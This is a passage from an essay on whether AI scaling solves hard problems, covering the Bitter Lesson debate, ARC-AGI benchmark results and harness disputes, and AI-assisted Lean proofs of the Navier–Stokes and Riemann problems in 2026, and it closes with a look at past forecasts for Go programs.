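The scaling law predicts a model's average error, but not which tasks it will master. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a hard logic problem, and a larger model raises the probability it gives the right answer from 0.01 to 0.99. The average loss falls by only 0.00005, too little to notice. Small improvements on each step can also greatly improve success on a long task. If a task takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task 0.5% of the time. At 99% per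 step, it succeeds 61% of the time. The loss can therefore fall smoothly while models suddenly succeed at some tasks and keep failing at others.

### The Bitter Lesson and the scaling hypothesis

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton argues that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first, but progress then stalls, and eventually a program with less built-in knowledge overtakes it by using far more computation for search and learning. Nielsen's notes on the essay quote Sutton's conclusion that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton attributes this pattern to computation getting exponentially cheaper while researchers plan as if they will always have today's amount.

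Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made a bolder argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), after GPT-3 appeared. A model first lowers its loss by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases. The remaining errors are then in places where prediction requires knowledge or reasoning, so the model must acquire these to improve further. On this view, developers can make a simple, general design bigger instead of finding a new idea for each ability.

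If Gwern is right, scale should eventually produce any ability that helps to predict the training data, which comes close to the claim that all intractable problems will yield to scale and data. The argument depends on how much of the remaining loss comes from reasoning, and the logic problem above shows that this share could be very small. Sutton's conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the most effective method for a problem may still fail to solve it. A network could be the best available tool for predicting children's grades and still have an R² of 0.2.

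Nielsen doubts that history is as simple as Sutton suggests. Sutton counts Deep Blue as a win for brute-force search because it examined about 200 million chess positions per second. But it judged them using roughly 8,000 features, many based on expert knowledge, such as the value of a rook on a file blocked by its own pawn when that pawn could capture an enemy pawn. Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that AlphaZero's method would have lost to Deep Blue in 1997. He also objects to Sutton's use of "ultimately", which could mean five years or a hundred. For some problems, such as factoring large numbers, better algorithms designed by people have contributed more than faster computers.

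The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that the convolutional networks behind recent successes in vision also contain human knowledge, in the network's structure instead of the program's rules. Like AlphaGo's critics, he complained that networks need far more examples than people do. He also objected that they use a lot of electricity.

Figures from OpenAI support part of Brooks's case. The computation used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months from about 2012, and grew 300,000-fold between the image classifier AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. At the earlier rate of doubling every two years, it would have grown about sixfold. Most of the growth came from developers paying to use more chips at once, so Sutton's explanation, that computation gets cheaper, accounts for little of it. In the same analysis, OpenAI estimates that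 the experiments introducing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about 350 times less computation than a project that searched automatically for better network designs. Scaling up came later, and it worked so well partly because people had already found a good design with relatively little computation.

### Built-in symmetries in physics

Nielsen quotes a more specific objection from the physicist Kyle Cranmer. Some problems in lattice field theory, where physicists simulate particles and forces on a grid of points, are nearly hopeless for ordinary networks, but networks with the symmetries built in can handle them. Cranmer suspects that learning without the built-in symmetries might take exponentially more data.

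As a simplified example, suppose there are two possible conventions at each of 100 grid points, and the choice between them doesn't affect the physics. Each physical situation then has about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, equivalent descriptions. A network with the symmetry built in automatically gives the same answer for all of them, while an ordinary network has to learn from examples that they are equivalent. More training data would hardly help the ordinary network, because no dataset could contain a noticeable fraction of the descriptions.

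Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed with Cranmer and suggested that Sutton's lesson applies more in fields such as protein folding, where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Since then, AlphaFold 3 has dropped much of AlphaFold 2's built-in geometry and still done well, which supports Sutton's lesson. But equivalent descriptions of a protein differ only by moving or rotating the whole molecule, so there are far fewer of them than for a grid with a separate choice at every point. Developers can cover them fairly well by training the network on randomly rotated copies.

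### A test designed to resist scale

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that AI researchers were measuring the wrong thing. Skill at a task says little about intelligence, because developers can buy skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, his measure averages the following over many tasks:

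difficulty of the generalisation / (built-in knowledge + experience)

If one Go player reaches a certain strength after 10,000 games and another reaches it after 30 million, they are equally skilled, but the first is much more intelligent by this measure.

Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape or to slide each object until it hits a wall. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as counting and the idea of an object. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old rules should help little.

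For several years, scaling up models barely improved scores on the test. In a post that Willison (2024) reproduces, Chollet says the score rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet had designed the test to expose the limits of such models, and he wrote of the o3 result that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". However, OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public practice puzzles.

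ARC-AGI-2 has the same format with harder rules, which often interact. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from the foundation that runs the tests, each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public. Up to ten people tried each one, so a typical person might not be able to solve them all. The best language-model score in May 2025 was 3.0%. By that December, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November.

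### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. When the test came out in March 2026, Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve all of the games and that the best of the leading AI systems scored about 0.5%.

The harness, the software that connects a model to the game, mattered a great deal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two kinds. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes a model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long histories.

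OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official list had passed the first level. Sol completed all six levels with its reasoning retained and its history condensed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it excludes companies' special settings to keep the comparison fair.

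In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. The fair comparison with Sol's 7.8% two months earlier is 62.7%, which is a large rise. Many reports used the 99.9% instead, but as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, that score and Sol's came from different harnesses.

Which harness is fairer to the model depends on the question. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to the conditions in which people played. But ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as people do, and thinks such a system should be able to succeed with the Standard harness.

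ARC Prize also counted how many actions each player needed, which directly measures how much experience it took to learn a game. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That median includes only people who completed the level, so the typical human player probably did worse than the baseline suggests.

Outside researchers have been cautious about the result. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that Astra's top score relied on a harness unavailable to OpenAI's rivals. This objection is now somewhat weaker, because by November ARC Prize listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. The list doesn't specify the harness for these scores, but it probably uses whichever one scored higher, since it gives Astra 99.95%.

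### Learning from checkable answers

Bigger models and more text can't fully explain these gains, since four years of scaling had raised the score on ARC-AGI-1 by only five percentage points. One important change was *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. A trained language model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A simple version adjusts the model the way self-play adjusted AlphaGo's policy network, but replaces the game's result with r − r̄, where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r̄ is the average of r over all attempts at that problem. If two attempts out of eight are right, r̄ is 0.25, so training makes each right attempt more likely with a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one less likely with a weight of 0.25.

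If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has less than a 1% chance of solving it at least once in eight. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on the earlier training on text to produce a model that sometimes succeeds.

The Chinese company DeepSeek tested this approach without first showing its model any human-written reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the share of problems the model solved on a well-known American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model also learned to write much longer answers, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches.

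This kind of training has produced much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming, and it can use a lot of computation. Sutton could fairly count it as another success for search and learning. But it requires a verifier, so we would also expect its success if the conditional claim were true.

### More computation for each question

A network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. A model can carry out a much longer calculation by writing out intermediate steps and using them as input. Developers can also let it make many attempts and choose among them. The returns from this extra computation also diminish. With 172 times the computation, o3's error rate on ARC-AGI-1 only about halved, from 24.3% to 12.5%.

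ARC Prize tested Astra with different amounts of reasoning. The table gives its scores on ARC-AGI-3 and the total cost of each run.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
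| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

More reasoning usually helped on the Standard harness, although the lowest setting did worse than no reasoning. On the Provider Adapter, more reasoning made almost no difference. Preserving the model's earlier work helped much more than letting it think longer on each turn, and was cheaper.

Other software around the model can also help. In a system called Tycho, a language model can have a program built to simulate the game and plan its moves. Tycho's developers reported a score of 100% on the public practice games in July, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, when no model had officially scored much above 30%. Because the score is self-reported and anyone can study the public games in advance, it's weaker evidence than a score on the games that ARC Prize keeps private.

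### Whether the skill transfers

If models learn most from tasks that can be checked automatically, the general claim depends on whether that skill carries over to tasks that can't. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* that it mostly doesn't. They think language models reason deeply only in fields like mathematics and coding, which already have precise concepts and rules. They propose training small specialist models on examples generated from explicit maps of each field's concepts. Their position paper relies on other people's experiments, some of which are less discouraging about whether skills carry over.

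*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 open models trained for reasoning. Most were better at mathematics, but few of the gains carried over to other subjects. The team then trained one model in two ways, using only mathematics problems. Imitating worked solutions often made the model worse at unrelated tasks, whereas reinforcement learning on the final answers improved it on many of them. So transfer seems to depend on the training method as well as the training data.

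Researchers also disagree about whether this training creates new abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each up to hundreds of attempts per problem. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given many. This suggests that training had mostly made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach. *ProRL* (2025), however, found that much longer training on more varied tasks produced solutions to some puzzles that the original model never solved. Both studies used models that are small by current standards, so their results may not hold for systems like Astra.

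The three ARC tests share a designer and all rely on core knowledge, but a current model's high score on one does not guarantee a high score on the next.

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September) | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September) | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 81.7% | 2.6% |

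Some of the variation may come from the harness, but Inkling 2 Small's low score shows that a model that is good at working out rules from examples can still be poor at discovering them through its own actions. Developers may also have trained some models on similar games, which would make a high score weaker evidence of transfer.

Astra's notes are evidence against the strongest version of Belova and colleagues' view. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact notation for each game, recording where the objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. It evidently didn't need anyone to supply precise concepts beforehand. But the games are unusually easy to describe precisely, because they have fixed rules, definite goals and actions with predictable effects. ARC Prize says that Astra's result is not proof of AGI and that the test doesn't capture the "complexity and open-endedness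 of the real world".

Evidence is harder to get for tasks without checkable answers, because somebody has to judge each answer. A researcher at Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, said in OpenAI's launch announcement that Astra approached legal work like "a discerning lawyer", according to Live Science. A blind comparison of Astra's drafts with lawyers' drafts would be much stronger evidence.

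## Research mathematics, where AI has reached open problems

Software can check a mathematical proof, whereas a person has to judge the quality of a legal draft. Research mathematics was still a hard test for AI, because an open problem has no known solution to imitate, a proof can run to hundreds of pages, and one wrong step can ruin it. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies and their mathematicians announced solutions to some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Outside experts have certified one of them, a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but others have not yet been fully checked.

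### How Lean checks a proof

Each step of a proof follows from earlier steps, known theorems or basic assumptions called axioms. Research papers skip steps that an expert can fill in, and these gaps can contain errors. Lean, a proof assistant from 2013, allows no gaps. An author writes the definitions, statement and proof as code, and a program called the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) reports that mathematicians have adopted Lean more widely than any other proof assistant and can build on its large library of theorems.

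For example, suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. They define a whole number n as even if n = 2k for some whole number k. If a = 2j and b = 2k, then a + b = 2(j + k), and Lean accepts the proof. But if they mistakenly let k be any real number, then 3 counts as even, because 3 = 2 × 1.5, and Lean will accept a valid proof that every whole number is even.

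Lean therefore guarantees only that the proof establishes the statement in the code. People have to check that this statement means what they intended and that the code adds no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, since a false axiom would make any statement provable.

With these precautions, Lean is an excellent verifier. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, because most sequences of valid steps lead nowhere useful. But a long proof breaks into smaller statements, called lemmas, that Lean can check separately. Lean can therefore confirm a model's partial progress, whereas a codebreaker gets no sign that a guessed key is almost right.

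### From contest problems to FrontierMath

The first successes were on problems with known answers. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students.

FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is much harder. Its top level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Tier 4 had 50 problems when it came out in July 2025, and the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

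Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to solve, a score of 5% on the whole set would be only about 9% on the sound ones. The bigger limitation is that the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers.

### What the Navier–Stokes problem asks

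On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a problem whose answer nobody knew. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and time, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (internal friction) and f is any external force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves. The right side adds the effects of pressure, friction and the external force. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed.

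Engineers use these equations to design aircraft and forecast the weather, but mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. It might instead "blow up", reaching unlimited speed within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. Proving any one of four statements would settle it:

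- A and B: with no external force, every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever. A concerns infinite space, and B concerns a flow that repeats periodically in space.
- C and D: for some smooth starting flow and some smooth external force, no smooth flow lasts forever. C concerns infinite space, and D the periodic case.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove statements C and D. The accompanying paper, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, constructs a flow that starts at rest and whose speed grows without bound in finite time, while its kinetic energy stays bounded. The energy can stay bounded because the fast region can shrink. If the region's width halves in every direction while its speed doubles, its volume falls to an eighth and the square of its speed quadruples, so its kinetic energy halves.

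It's easy to design a flow that blows up and then calculate the force it needs, by rearranging the first equation:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p − ν∇²u

Normally this force blows up too, which the problem doesn't allow. The hard part is finding a flow whose growing terms cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches "like spaghetti".

The proof of C involves an external force, so it doesn't contradict statement A, which concerns a fluid with no force on it. Such a fluid might still flow smoothly forever. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the result also has no immediate practical consequences, because real fluids consist of molecules, while the equations treat them as perfectly continuous.

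### Ten thousand agents and 88 hours

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they put the model to work on all six still open. They ran it as many separate agents, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message other agents in their group. Different groups worked on different versions of each problem.

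OpenAI also gave the agents some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that solutions to these equations can blow up without any external force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result and passed the most useful ideas from group to group. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents working at once, reached a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it.

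Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes his colleague Noam Brown on the six problems: "We didn't expect it to solve any." The agents produced the mathematics, but people decided which problem should get more computation and when to share ideas between groups.

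### Who deserves the credit

The rumours were about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had worked for nearly a year on related equations, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. By 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth external force. They announced it earlier than planned, late on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster apologised for one of their three papers, which he called "AI slop".

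Buckmaster said he asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained drafts of their work, and received no answer. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of the work before its release, but it accepts that its models may have benefited from records of how the pair used its products, with identifying details removed. It recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem and notes that its own Euler result is for the case without a force. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use these companies' tools for unpublished work.

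If the drafts did reach the training data, the model had more help than it seems, and the success is weaker evidence of what it can do. Even the rumour was useful, because it suggested that a Millennium problem was within reach and worth spending millions of dollars on computation.

Both teams relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid whose method stacks infinitely many smooth flows in layers so that the combination blows up. By 2023 the pair had used it to produce a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, but the combined force wasn't smooth. Both teams seem to have managed the remaining step, making the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, told Quanta Magazine he was thrilled and called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

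According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), mathematicians in such races now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form that people can follow.

### What outside experts have checked

OpenAI's code repository *NavierStokesAndEuler* describes its formal theorems in words that match statements C and D. Someone still has to confirm that the code defines terms such as "smooth" in the way the prize problem does. For example, if the code required the force to be smooth only until the flow blew up, the theorem would be nearly worthless, because a flow designed to blow up would satisfy it.

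A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found a different mismatch. On 6 October it published its conclusion that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean check doesn't verify the written one, and people would have to check it line by line.

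The Clay Mathematics Institute has worded its statements cautiously. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled", and in December the institute still referred to "claims". Its prize rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

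On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can blow up with no external force. That would answer the question OpenAI's result left open. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that the proof depends on a numerical certificate the pair had not yet released, and that nobody outside the team had reported checking it.

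### The Riemann Hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The Riemann zeta function is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

when the real part of s is above 1, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to other complex numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, every other zero has a real part of exactly ½. This would limit how irregularly the prime numbers can occur. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x and Li(x) is the standard estimate of it, then for some constant C and all x from 2 upwards,

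|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C × √x × log x

Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps. He admitted he didn't yet fully understand parts of the proof, which was about 17 million lines of Lean code.

The checks on this proof are more thorough than those on Navier–Stokes. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports compiling all 175,187 files and confirming that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel also accepted the proof. Rubinstein also explains why the formal statements match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a joint statement from the communities of Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certifying "both the statement and the proof". Five days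 after the announcement, a group at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, and the shorter version also passed.

There is now very little room for doubt that the proof is correct, but few people yet understand why it works. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide reduces the argument to thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove in ordinary mathematical language. The Clay institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) says the institute's principles cover both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

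### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published a much larger batch of 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families. A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results came from one fixed procedure, and the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

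The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximation algorithms. Another manuscript claims that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a result that would be redundant if the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct.

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) says that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. According to a company representative cited in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians on the release, but the group has not endorsed the results.

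Three withdrawals out of 722 is low, but the count mostly reflects the errors OpenAI found in a day. Outside mathematicians need much longer to read hundreds of papers, so the number of remaining errors is unknown. The formalised results are more reliable, if someone has checked their statements.

Later in October, OpenAI also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which bears on the limits of optimisation. Suppose a program must decide whether all the conditions in a MAX-3SAT list can hold at once. The hypothesis is that, for some fixed δ > 0, no algorithm can do this for every list with n variables in fewer than about

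2^(δn)

steps. If it is false, there are faster algorithms than most experts expected, but they may still need far more than polynomial time. The disproof therefore wouldn't show that P = NP, and the limits that rest on P ≠ NP would still apply. OpenAI released the model's output so that experts could examine it.

### Counting the failures

In September, before publishing the manuscripts, OpenAI said, without naming the problems, that its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. That could be true whether the model had attempted 110 problems or 10,000. The first would be good evidence that open problems in general are yielding, while the second would suggest that the method suits a small minority of them. We can't tell which from a list of successes without also knowing the number of attempts.

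Epoch AI reports results on 68 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős, who left hundreds of questions in number theory, combinatorics and other fields. The best model solved 2 under a fixed budget and reportedly 5 across all attempts.

| Problems | Attempted | Solved or claimed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Erdős problems, fixed budget | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| Open Erdős problems, all attempts | 68 | 5 | 7% |
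| OpenAI's evaluation | about 4,000 | 372 families published | 9% |
| OpenAI's attempt at the Millennium problems | 6 | 1 | 17% |

These percentages are not comparable success rates. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, so its model may have solved more of the 4,000 problems than it published. But some of the published proofs may be wrong, and counting only results with a Lean version would lower the 9% to about 4%. OpenAI also put uneven effort into the Millennium problems, taking agents away from the other five once Navier–Stokes looked promising.

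The problems also have to be open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. As The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains, the model had found solutions that other people had already published. Finding them was useful, but it wasn't new mathematics. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, had used "open" to mean only that he didn't know of a solution.

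A failure doesn't show that a problem is out of reach, either. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p, the chance that one attempt solves a problem, is 0.01, at least one of a hundred independent attempts will succeed 63% of the time. If p is 0.0001, that falls to 1%, which is hard to distinguish from p = 0. The general claim is true only if p is above zero for every problem, or becomes so with more scale. Five solved Erdős problems hardly establish this, though it could still be true despite the sixty-three unsolved ones.

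Newer models can also succeed where older ones failed. Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann Hypothesis when asked, though it found a lesser result. By November, Alpöge and Claude had a proof of the hypothesis.

### Are open problems yielding in general?

An optimist can point to the speed and breadth of these results. One general kind of model produced them across number theory, geometry, algebra, mathematical physics and other fields. Within about three months, AI-assisted work produced a probable solution to one Millennium problem and a certified proof of another. On this reading, the unsolved Erdős problems need only more computation or the next model.

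The other reading is that the problems AI can solve are checkable and close to existing work. Navier–Stokes fits this reading well, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already supplied a strategy. The agents also proved the version with an external force, where whoever constructs the flow can choose a force to suit it.

The Yang–Mills problem has two parts. The first is to give a rigorous mathematical basis to the equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. The second is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI announced a proof of the first part in October. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, after checking that the Lean statement matched the problem. The proof builds on techniques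 that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, said that "if there had been ten Balabans", people would have finished the first part by the 1990s. He sees no similar starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off".

The Riemann Hypothesis is harder to explain as a problem close to existing work. The proof uses published theorems, and Alpöge steered the work towards a simpler problem he already understood. But many experts had spent little time on the hypothesis because they saw no clear way to prove it. If people call it close only because a proof now exists, they can't use closeness to predict which problems will be solved. Witten's guess about the mass gap is more useful because a proof in the next year or two would count against it.

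The Riemann and Yang–Mills results persuaded outside experts largely because of Lean, so they don't show whether AI would do as well without a verifier. Hindustan Times makes the same point about medicine and materials science, which have no comparable verifier. Even in mathematics, not every problem will yield to scale. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. That applies to neural networks of any size, though the theorem doesn't identify any particular famous problem as out of reach.

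Explanation is one part of mathematics that has no automatic check. James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99% certain that Alpöge's proof was correct, but said of the hypothesis, "We really wanted to know why it was true." Lean can't measure how well a proof explains that. AI may still help, since Rubinstein wrote his guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini, but mathematicians will have to judge whether the guide explains the proof.

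## How milestones moved forecasts of AI progress

Noam Brown didn't expect OpenAI's agents to solve any of the six open Millennium problems, and AlphaGo had similarly surprised many Go experts ten years earlier. Such surprise can reflect poor forecasts as well as a sudden jump in AI progress, and a few people had forecast Go quite well.

### Predictions about Go

In 1997, the year Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, the astrophysicist and Go fan Piet Hut told the New York Times that computers might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go. Smithsonian magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* quotes his reasoning that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of learning. This was good evidence that the programs were weak, but little evidence of how fast they were improving.

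Brundage collected several later forecasts, and the table adds those of Hut and of Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association.

| Date | Forecaster | Time until a program would beat the best players |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Piet Hut | 100 years, perhaps longer |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer | 4 years |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom, designer of Crazy Stone | About 10 years |
| 2015 | Michael Bowling, a researcher on poker programs | 5 years at most |
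| January 2016 | Jon Diamond | 5 to 10 years, before he heard about AlphaGo |

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, so Bowling's forecast was right, Yamashita's was off by one year, and Coulom's was off by about eight. Yamashita had simply extended the trend in Go programs' strength.

Other experts gave no date. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, Go*, wrote that progress had slowed in recent years but that programs would "eventually" play as well as human grandmasters. They were among the developers of Fuego, which in 2009 had beaten a world-class professional on a small 9-by-9 board. They planned to improve the random playouts by adding a little knowledge of the game, such as a database of common 3-by-3 patterns. Their article doesn't discuss neural networks, so it was in effect a forecast for the existing method.

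People who agreed on how fast Go programs were improving could still disagree about when they would beat the best players. In 2012 the program Zen reached an amateur rank of 5 dan on an online server, and programs had been gaining roughly one rank a year. If the world's best players were about five ranks ahead, programs would catch up around 2017. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same rate in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* but thought that beating the world champion might take about a decade, which implies a much larger gap. The gap is easy to overestimate because, as Grace (2020) notes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, the top ratings seem to be closer together than the lower ones.

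Earlier mistakes also influenced some forecasts. At an event for Alan Turing's centenary in June 2012, a moderator asked an audience that included many eminent computer scientists when computers would master Go. Only one person seems to have chosen less than ten years. Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, had just described a chess championship around 1980 at which everyone but him was far too optimistic about computers. His story may have made the audience too cautious. The show of hands was also confusing, because some people apparently took "50 years" to mean "within 50 years" and others "in about 50 years".

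### What a surprise measures

A standard measure of how surprising an event is depends only on the probability that somebody gave it beforehand:

surprise = −log₂ P(event)

The day before the first game against Lee, forecasters on the public platforms Good Judgment Open and Metaculus gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning the match. Its win was therefore about 0.6 bits of surprise for them, compared with 3.3 bits for someone who had given it a 10% chance. The result was the same for everyone, so the difference reflects their forecasts, not how much AI had progressed.

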